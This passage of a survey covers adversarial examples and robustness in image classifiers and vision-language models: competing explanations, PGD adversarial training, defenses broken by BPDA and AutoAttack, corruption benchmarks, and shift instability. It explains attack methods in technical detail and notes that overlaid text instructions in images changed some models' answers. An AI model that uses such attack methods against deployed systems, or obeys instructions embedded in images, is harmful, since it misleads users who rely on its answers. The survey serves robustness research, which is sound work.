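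Mouton and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a network loses by avoiding fragile features. On the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08%. But when they applied changes such as blur, noise and altered contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 45.78% and the ordinary one 24.89%. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the changes were artificial, so these figures aren't a reliable forecast of accuracy on a hospital's own scanners.

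### Images unlike the training data

Another explanation is that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the tiny part of the space of possible images that real photographs occupy. Almost any random setting of an image's 3,072 values looks like static. If a small attack pushes an image off the manifold, the network has no training examples there from which to learn the right answer.

Nobody can say exactly which images lie on the manifold of natural photographs. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) therefore uses an invented task where the manifold is known. A program draws a curve from 1,200 numbers, and the network has to predict whether the curve crosses itself. The program can draw unlimited examples and compute the correct label for each. After training on 66 million images of 60 by 60 pixels, the network scored 98.75%.

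A search over pixel values, with a Euclidean budget of 0.15, cut accuracy to 12.86%. Kindermans and Staats then searched over the 1,200 numbers behind the curve instead, so that every altered image was still a curve the program could draw, and they recomputed the correct label each time. Accuracy fell only to 94.8%. The two budgets aren't directly comparable, because one limits changes to pixels and the other limits changes to the numbers, but 94.8% was the lowest accuracy across nine budgets that spanned a 256-fold range.

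Many of the remaining mistakes were on curves that people would find hard too, such as near misses.

Kindermans and Staats also tried expanding the manifold. They trained a network on images with Gaussian noise, so that slightly altered images were no longer unfamiliar, and accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training on noise hardly helped, probably because their noise was no larger than the attack, whereas here it was 32 times as large. With 3,600 pixels, the √n factor from the linear account is 60, so noise 32 times as large would move the score about half as far as the attack does, which is enough to give the network difficult examples during training.

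It is much less clear how far this carries over to photographs. Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that noise training has worked far less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Even on their own task, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell to 88.52% when they doubled the height and width of the images and kept the change per pixel the same. They had also used about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet contains.

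The manifold explanation also doesn't account for why a wrong answer is so close in the particular directions that a search finds. Off the manifold, a network's answer is unconstrained but not necessarily wrong. Random noise also takes an image off the manifold, yet noise of the same size as an attack rarely changes the answer.

### How much of image space one class fills

Several theorems put the blame on high-dimensional space itself. One, by Shafahi and colleagues, says that an image in a class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

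1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the space, and the network must assign the class less than half of the space. If the images were spread evenly, U would be 1, and the probability would exceed 99.999% with ε = 1.74, the Euclidean size of changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. But real classes are packed into tiny regions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that this packing gets tighter as image resolution rises, which can make U so large that the formula guarantees nothing. Their attacks still got easier at higher resolution, so the theorem doesn't explain that trend.

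Salvatore and colleagues look instead at the images that a network accepts. They define its "perceptual manifold" for a class c as

{x in [0,1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9}

which is every possible image that the network assigns to c with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from an image of pure random noise, repeatedly follow the gradient that raises the network's confidence in c, and clip the pixel values to stay between 0 and 1. They stop when confidence passes 90%.

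They then measure how many directions the samples spread out in, using the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it equals

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Ten equal variances with all the rest zero would give 10. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class it was about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighboring samples, gave about 20. (Strictly speaking, the accepted set has all 3,072 dimensions, because from any image inside it one can move slightly in every direction. The ratio measures how evenly it spreads.)

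The accepted images mostly look like static. With CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, the ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528. It was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

To connect dimension with attacks, Salvatore and colleagues work out a toy case. They treat the accepted set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point is then roughly

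(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Each direction that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060. The second term depends on the ellipsoid's size. With the sizes they chose, the total falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

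That is a big drop, but not big enough to account for real attacks, because changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The toy model shows why a set that spreads in more directions should be closer to everything else, but it doesn't explain why adversarial examples are as close as they are.

### Does high dimension cause the problem?

Salvatore and colleagues predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and found a clear correlation across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones. Random starting images were also further from a manifold when its dimension was lower. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, a few samples from the lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs and deer.

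They regard excess dimension as the fundamental reason for adversarial examples. The correlation can't establish that, because nobody changed the dimension while holding the rest of the training fixed. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness without one causing the other.

The measurement also has two problems. First, robust networks are usually only 60–70% confident on photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary ones are often above 95%. A 90% threshold is therefore much harder for a robust network to reach, which may shrink its accepted set. Second, every sample starts as random noise, which has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a small change is enough to pass the threshold, the samples remain mostly noise and the ratio stays high, but a large change can lower it. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how far the search had to move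 the samples, which is itself close to a measure of robustness.

One of the networks also fits the causal claim poorly. It had 43% accuracy under attack, but its participation ratio for "frog" was still 3,016. Evidently, a network can become much more robust while its accepted set for a class stays almost as spread out as before.

An earlier study partly supports the dimension account and partly counts against it. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, took random low-dimensional slices through the space of images and searched each slice for an image that the network would confidently put in a chosen class. Slices with far fewer than 3,072 dimensions were enough, which implies that the accepted sets have more than 3,000. The searches started from training images, so the high figure isn't just a product of starting from noise. However,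 networks that were more accurate and more resistant to corrupted images had higher-dimensional sets. Corruption is a different kind of change from an adversarial one, but this result means that lower dimension isn't a general sign of a better network.

The missing experiment is to train networks to have lower-dimensional accepted sets, without showing them adversarial examples, and then attack them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) did this kind of experiment for a different proposed cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. The features then overlap, so an attacker can disturb one by slightly activating many others. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, Gorton and Lewis increased the overlap by making the features rarer, and the networks generally became easier to attack.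 Adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces overlap, and they could measure overlap only indirectly.

### What the networks have learned

If fragile features are the cause, a network has learned something true about the photographs, though not what people would use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) treats such features as useful for prediction, not as leftovers of overfitting. That view counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' picture of the network as a false front. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on patterns people can't recognize, no explanation of its answers can be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people.

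The manifold account suggests that a network can learn a task well where it has data and still not give sensible answers for inputs near that data. On the dimension account, the network has learned to tell cats from dogs without learning to rule out other things that aren't cats. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen a sign of this when their network confidently classified random noise as digits.

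Most of these explanations can be true at once. Nakkiran's results show that one network can have both useful fragile features and meaningless weak spots, and that the search method affects which ones an attack finds. An attack can also use a real feature and still leave the manifold, by exaggerating a pattern that occurs faintly in real photographs until the image no longer resembles any photograph. A network with no training off the manifold may confidently accept a huge range of images there, which would produce the high dimension that Salvatore and colleagues measured. The high dimension would then mostly describe the problem rather than explain it.

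The accounts conflict only when one is treated as the whole explanation. Fragile features can't be the whole explanation, because Nakkiran's black and white images contained none and the network was still easy to fool. Leaving the manifold can't be the whole explanation either, because a search restricted to drawable curves still found some errors. No experiment has yet changed dimension directly to test whether it is the root cause.

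## How well do image classifiers withstand worst-case changes?

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets almost every test image wrong if an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The best defended classifier still gets 73.71% right, at least against the attacks people have tried on it. Nearly all the progress has come from refining adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced with a single-step attack. Many other defenses seemed to work at first but failed against better-designed attacks.

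### Training against the worst change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as one formula:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack, which searches for the allowed change δ that raises the loss J most. The outer part is training, which adjusts the parameters θ to minimize that maximum loss on average. If even the true maximum loss were small, no allowed change could fool the network.

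Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget around the image and repeats the update

x ← clip(x + α·sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)))

Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, as the fast gradient sign method does. It then clips any value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and α is 2. The value must then stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 97 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, and then stops at 108. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so the value can also start to fall once other pixels have changed.

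Training then updates the parameters on the altered images as if they were ordinary ones. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the altered images truly maximize it. Neither condition holds exactly here, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

When trained with seven PGD steps per image, the network correctly classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. When trained on single-step attacks at this budget, the network learned to handle only the narrow set of changes those attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD. Network size also mattered, since some small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

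PGD could still have missed much worse changes. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. This has held up well for their own network, as stronger attacks have since lowered the released version's accuracy under attack only to 44.04%.

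### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can miss harmful changes, so the accuracy measured under it is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing worst-case accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

Certificates give a lower bound on worst-case accuracy by proving, for individual images, that no allowed change alters the classifier's answer. One small CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard has a proven worst-case accuracy of at least 32.24%, and the best attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true worst-case accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unchanged images correctly. For the most accurate robust networks, only the upper bound from attacks is informative.

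### Defenses that hid the gradient

A defense can make attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. For example, it might round every pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to find harmful changes, even though they still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses from one leading conference whose designers claimed they could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on misleading or unusable gradients. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the designers' limits on input changes.

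"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes a different attack for each way a defense can make gradients unusable. When a step such as rounding destroys the gradient, the attacker runs the network normally but computes the gradient as if the step were a smooth one that does almost the same thing. This is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Rounding barely changes an image, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding. When a defense changes the image at random before classifying it, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. When a defense runs a long internal loop, which can make gradients vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem so that the attack doesn't have to go through the loop.

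Mądry and colleagues' network was one of the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy.

Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs: a single-step attack beats a many-step one, random guessing finds errors that gradient-based attacks miss, or an attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had cautioned.

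### A standard attack

Designers of defenses usually tested their own work and could easily choose a weak attack by accident. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to avoid tuning an attack for each new defense. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

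Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that make the network's scores worse.

The two PGD versions differ in their loss, because the usual one has a weakness. If a network multiplies all its scores by 100, its answers stay the same, but a lead of 5 over the next class becomes a lead of 500. The probability of the next class is then about 10⁻²¹⁷, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes zero with it. Croce and Hein's alternative is

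−(score of the right class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so this loss doesn't change. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets particular wrong classes.

The choice of loss can greatly change the measured accuracy. One defended network kept 89.48% accuracy against the PGD version with the usual loss, but 0.00% with the new loss. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 defended networks without random components. For all but one, accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

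Croce and colleagues made AutoAttack the standard test for the RobustBench leaderboard. They exclude networks whose gradients are zero, networks that behave randomly, and networks that run an optimization loop on each input. These exclusions closely match the three causes that Athalye and colleagues had found. RobustBench also records any later attack that does better than AutoAttack, and several have:

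| Defense | Accuracy under AutoAttack | After later attacks | Same network without the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, added to the current leader | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block, added to a 2021 network | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's internal features. The attacks that showed it gave no real gain combined AutoAttack's two PGD versions with BPDA, a technique from 2018. The neural ODE defense's lower accuracy figure came partly from input changes tuned to fool the defense's underlying network. In all three cases, the best current estimate of accuracy under attack is lower with the defense than without it. The defenses had appeared to help because AutoAttack was less effective against the modified networks.

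### The best results so far

The record on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, has risen by about 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' network:

| Year of publication | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Best-known accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | Yes | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
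| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks also got bigger, so the table can't separate the effect of the data from that of size. Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* (July 2026) that the newest model on RobustBench still dated from 2024.

On ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. Their network had a billion parameters, five times as many as the largest earlier robust networks, and trained on more than a billion images. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every training image needs its own attack. To reduce it, they trained mostly on shrunken images with single-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. In a test on a smaller network, shrinking the images cut computation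 by 75% and lowered accuracy under attack by only two points. More widely used robust networks score lower. For example, Swin-L, with about 200 million parameters, gets 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

More training data doesn't always improve robustness. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found that adversarially trained networks merely memorize the hardest training images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy under attack on test images began to fall just as accuracy on the 10,000 hardest training images began to rise. Dropping hard images improved robustness, as did keeping them but training the network to be less certain of their labels.

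*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the 2024 paper that introduced the leading CIFAR-10 model, predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at around 90% no matter how much data and computation went into training. It also described scaling alone as an impractical way to get far above the current record.

### What robustness costs

Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.3% on clean images, while the same design with ordinary training could reach 95.2%. Bunzel measured this gap across the field by comparing the models on RobustBench with ordinary networks. When an ordinary network of exactly the same design was available, the robust models were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet, and 14 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The ordinary networks' scores came from published papers and model collections,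 so differences in training recipes account for some of the gap.

The CIFAR-10 leader classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, only about a point less than the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison (94.78%). But the leader is larger and was trained on 300 million additional images, and both advantages might have helped an ordinary network too. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers score 99.5%.

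In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued that making a classifier robust can unavoidably reduce its accuracy. Their example is a task with one strong feature that is usually right and many faint features that are very accurate only when combined. Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 faint ones, each averaging 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding up the faint features gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can move each value by 0.06 can make every faint feature look as it would in the other class, so the sum is wrong 99.9% of the time. No classifier can rely on the faint features for clean data and also withstand this attack, so the robust choice is to use the strong feature and accept 95% accuracy.

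Morris, Murray and Stinson prove a more optimistic result in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (October 2026). They consider tasks with two classes and let training choose any classifier, however complicated. They then compare the boundary of the most robust classifier with that of the most accurate one. The distance between the two is at most a constant times the budget ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. In both cases, the robust boundary approaches the most accurate one as the budget shrinks.

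This is consistent with the 2018 example because the theorem bounds how far the boundary moves, not how many more mistakes the classifier makes. In the example, nearly every input lies within 0.06 of the ideal boundary, so even a small shift can cause many more mistakes.

We can also conclude little about real image classifiers from the theorem. In the smooth case, its constant grows in proportion to the number of input values. The version for finite data requires roughly (1/ε)^(Cd) training examples, where d is the number of input values and C is between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255, that is more than 10^6,900 images even if C is 1.5. The theorem does show that robustness and accuracy need not conflict much in principle when the budget is small, the classifier is flexible enough and data are plentiful.

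### Robust networks still don't see as people do

Worst-case accuracy is a valid measure only if no allowed change alters the correct label. This condition fails for large budgets. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture into a uniform gray square. Even a budget of 0.4 may be too large on MNIST. An attacker can then fade a pen stroke from 1 to 0.6 and darken blank paper from 0 to 0.4, which may be enough to make one digit look like another.

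If a small change turns an image into one of a different class, a network that keeps its original answer is wrong, but a standard robustness test counts it as right. In 2019, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues called this failure excessive invariance. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues looked for examples by aligning a digit with a similar-looking digit from another class, then changing the first toward the second as far as the test's size limit allowed. People then saw a different digit, but robust networks often kept the old label. Some of these networks were certified to keep the same answer under any change within the limit, so they were certain to mislabel these images. Training for robustness made these errors more common.

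The problem also occurs beyond handwritten digits. The 2024 scaling study estimated that people, too, would score only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, because some of the attacked images no longer match their original labels. If that is right, a network that scored 100% would disagree with people on some of the images.

Robust networks also disagree with people about images well outside the perturbation budget. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four robust ImageNet classifiers, including Swin-L. For each pair of classifiers, they searched for images that the two confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the results contained object-like shapes. It produced 1,008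 images covering all six pairs of classifiers and eight classes. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

On images built to make one classifier disagree with another, the four classifiers matched individual participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority judgment of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, no classifier matched their choice more than 54.5% of the time.

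These low scores result partly from the design. The two classifiers always disagree, so whichever label a participant picks, exactly one of them matches it. The average across all four classifiers therefore had to be 50%. But in Reznik and colleagues' simulations, a single classifier that labeled the images as people do would have scored about 86%, and none of the four came close to that.

Classifiers that were not used to make the images give better evidence, because the study's design did not lower their scores. Seventeen other robust networks matched participants' choices 60.7% to 73.2% of the time, which is clearly better than chance but well below the majority judgment of other people, which matched at least 85.9% of the time. Networks that were more accurate under attack did not agree with people significantly more often, although seventeen networks are too few to rule out a modest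 link.

The participants had only two labels to choose from, and might have called some of the images something else. The comparison also favors people because nobody searched for images that one participant would label differently from the rest. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual people may have blind spots that such a search would reveal.

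## How do image models cope with changes nobody chose to cause errors?

Cameras shake, lenses get dirty, and phones recompress the pictures people send. These changes don't depend on which model will process the picture, so accuracy under attack is a poor guide to how often they cause mistakes. To estimate that, testers use blind changes, where they fix a family of changes and a set of strengths in advance and give every model the same altered images.

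### ImageNet-C

Later tests of this kind followed ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. Three corruptions add noise, four add blur (out of focus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), and four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The other four are changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

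Fog hides more than a change in brightness does, so they scored each corruption against the errors of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier. If E₁ to E₅ are a network's error rates at the five severities, its corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

The network's mCE is the mean over all 15 corruptions, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, scored 76.7.

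A network can get a low mean corruption error (mCE) just by being more accurate on clean images. Suppose its error rates at five severities of fog are 30, 36, 44, 55 and 65%, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. Its corruption error for fog is 230/350, or 66%. But if it gets 24% of clear photographs wrong and AlexNet gets 43.5% wrong, fog added 110 points to its total and 132.5 to AlexNet's, a ratio of 83%. About half of its apparent advantage in fog therefore comes from its better accuracy on clear photographs. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted clean errors this way, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

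The mCE also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, although JPEG compression affects far more of most people's photographs than frosted-glass blur does. It is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't predict a network's error rate on photographs from any particular camera.

Newer models do much better. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 classifiers on a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes. Average accuracy stayed close to or above 60%, and the scores of recent models had leveled off.

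*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) extended the approach to vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words. It used 49 kinds of change, most at three severities, giving 133 settings. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, nine open models scored 85% to 91% with clean images. Averaged across the settings, their scores fell by only about 1.7 to 3.5 points.

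A few settings did far more damage. The worst for each model, typically resampling or stretching the image, lowered scores by 26 to 34 points. How bad an image looked was also a poor guide to the effect. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by 1.6.

### Why a one-pixel shift can change the answer

Shifting a picture slightly is a milder change than any of these corruptions, and convolutional networks should handle it by design. A convolutional layer applies the same small detector across the whole image, so when the image moves, the map of the detector's responses moves with it. If the network then sums each map, the totals should be the same wherever the object is.

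Moving a photograph by one pixel can change the label an image model gives it. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) applied the same kind of one-pixel shift to every ImageNet photograph they tested, without searching for a shift that would cause an error. With photographs cropped as they are in training, the top label changed about 5% to 14% of the time for VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. When they shrank each photograph and placed it on a larger black background, the rate reached 30% for some networks.

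The main cause is subsampling. To save computation, many layers keep only every second response. Suppose a detector responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at its center. If the layer keeps only even-numbered positions, it keeps the response to an eye at position 10 but discards the response to one at position 11. In the InceptionResNetV2 network, the subsampling steps multiply to a factor of 60, so the design guarantees the same answer only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in each direction, or one shift in 3,600.

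Signal processing has a rule for avoiding this. The sampling theorem says that samples capture a signal fully only if there are at least two for every cycle of its fastest variation. With fewer samples, sharp detail shows up as something else, which engineers call aliasing. The standard remedy is to blur before subsampling. But blurring isn't enough in a neural network, as Azulay and Weiss point out. A simplified version of their example shows why:

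| Step | Original | Shifted by one | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's responses | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Blur | 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Keep every second value | 0, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Set values below 2 to zero | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 0 |

Blurring keeps the two sums equal through the subsampling, but the nonlinear step at the end makes them differ again. Networks with added blur still changed their label about 15% of the time on shrunken photographs. A small CIFAR-10 network with no subsampling was perfectly stable, but that design takes too much computation for large images.

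Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly cropped photographs teaches a network to ignore shifts mainly in photographs like those in the training set, where photographers tended to center the subject and fill the frame with it. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of photographs that closely resembled training images, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time.

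Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, repeated the test on newer models. Some had far more training data. Another, AFC, has an architecture that guarantees the same answer after a cyclic shift, in which pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. But when a real camera turns slightly, one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters. Shifman and Weiss imitated this by moving a crop across a larger photograph.

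| Model | Label changes, random one-pixel shift | Label changes, worst one-pixel shift | Closest match changes, worst one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

The paper's headline figure of about 40% comes from the last column. This test used the model's internal representation of a photograph to find the most similar of 1,300 others in the same class, then checked whether a shift changed the match. That is much stricter than checking whether the label stays the same, because two photographs of golf balls may be almost equally good matches for a third, and a tiny change in the representation can switch between them. For someone who only needs the label, the relevant figure for DINOv2 is 2.4%, or 6.6% in the worst case.

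Shifman and Weiss also found a way to reduce the problem with little computation. They score every possible crop of an image with a fixed rule and give the network only the highest-scoring crop. A shifted photograph contains nearly all the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest. For DINOv2, this cut the rate of label changes under the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6% to 1.3%, but lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%.

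### Random and worst-case versions of the same change

The gap between random and worst-case results grows with a larger family of changes. Engstrom and colleagues also ran their rotation and shift test on ImageNet, with shifts of up to 24 pixels. To make the network more robust, they tried training it on randomly rotated and shifted images. They also tried drawing ten random versions of each training image and training on the one with the highest loss.

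| Training | Unchanged images | One random rotation and shift | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| Worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Training on random changes raised accuracy under random changes by five percentage points but barely changed worst-case accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, the same kind of training raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9%. Better average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee better worst-case accuracy, so researchers have to measure both.

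Rotating and shifting a picture can push part of the object out of the frame, which might explain the errors. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. The standard ImageNet network's accuracy still fell from 73.6% on unchanged images to 46.6% under random rotations and shifts, and to 15.4% in the worst case.

A defense that fails in the worst case may still help with ordinary changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a test called ImageNet-P from short sequences in which a picture gradually slides, tilts or brightens, and counted how often a network's label changed from one frame to the next. A network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defense that attackers had already beaten, was substantially more stable on this test.

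### Questions about pictures

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 altered versions of each picture and asked vision-language models the same question about each version. They shifted pictures by up to 16 pixels, shrank them by 10%, rotated them by 30 degrees, added or trimmed borders, and overlaid short texts. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, used a similar set of 24 changes on newer open models. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made physics pictures slightly lighter or darker, with 15 random draws for each.

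| Model | Altered versions per picture | Versions that changed the answer | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27 | 7% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 8% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 14% | 93% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 24 | 7.9% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | Not reported | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | Not reported | 9.6% |

The last column, like a worst-of-k score, depends on the number of versions, so it isn't comparable between studies. It is also lower than it would be if changed answers were spread evenly, because they were concentrated on certain pictures. If each of 27 versions had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, 86% of pictures would have at least one change, but the figure for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 36%.

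GPT-4o's 93% comes almost entirely from the overlaid text, which affected 92% of its pictures. Some of these texts were instructions such as "Answer 'No'", which a model might reasonably read and follow. Wani and colleagues separated the effect of instructions from that of the overlay itself in Qwen3-VL-2B. Boxes containing an instruction changed 19.2% of answers, boxes of random letters 6.4%, and empty boxes 4.3%. Small shifts are a fairer test of stability, and they changed GPT-4o's answer at least once for 19% of pictures.

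Rotation has a similar problem, because the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" can depend on which way up the picture is. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore separated questions that depend on orientation from those that don't. Answers to the first group were much less stable, but rotation also changed many answers in the second.

As with paraphrased questions, overall accuracy doesn't reflect most of this instability. When Wani and colleagues shifted pictures, 694 of Qwen3-VL-2B's 27,944 answers went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right. Accuracy fell by less than 0.3 points, although 4.7% of the answers had switched between right and wrong.

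Larger models were not more stable than smaller ones in the same family. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was more accurate than the 4-billion one, but it changed at least one answer for 67.1% of pictures, compared with 47.1% for the smaller model. Across families, though, Jung and colleagues found that more accurate models changed fewer answers. On their physics questions, GPT-5.5 was 93.2% accurate and changed its answer for 9.6% of pictures, while Gemma-3-12B was 47.8% accurate and changed its answer for 62.4%.

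The figures for the two commercial models may be too high because some answers may have changed at random. Jung and colleagues could make the open models' output exactly repeatable, but for commercial models they used deterministic settings only where these were available. If a model randomly gave a different answer to the same picture in 1% of runs, about 14% of pictures would get at least one changed answer in 15 runs. Sending each unaltered picture 15 times as a control would show how much of the effect comes from the lighting rather than chance.

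### Are stable answers more often right?

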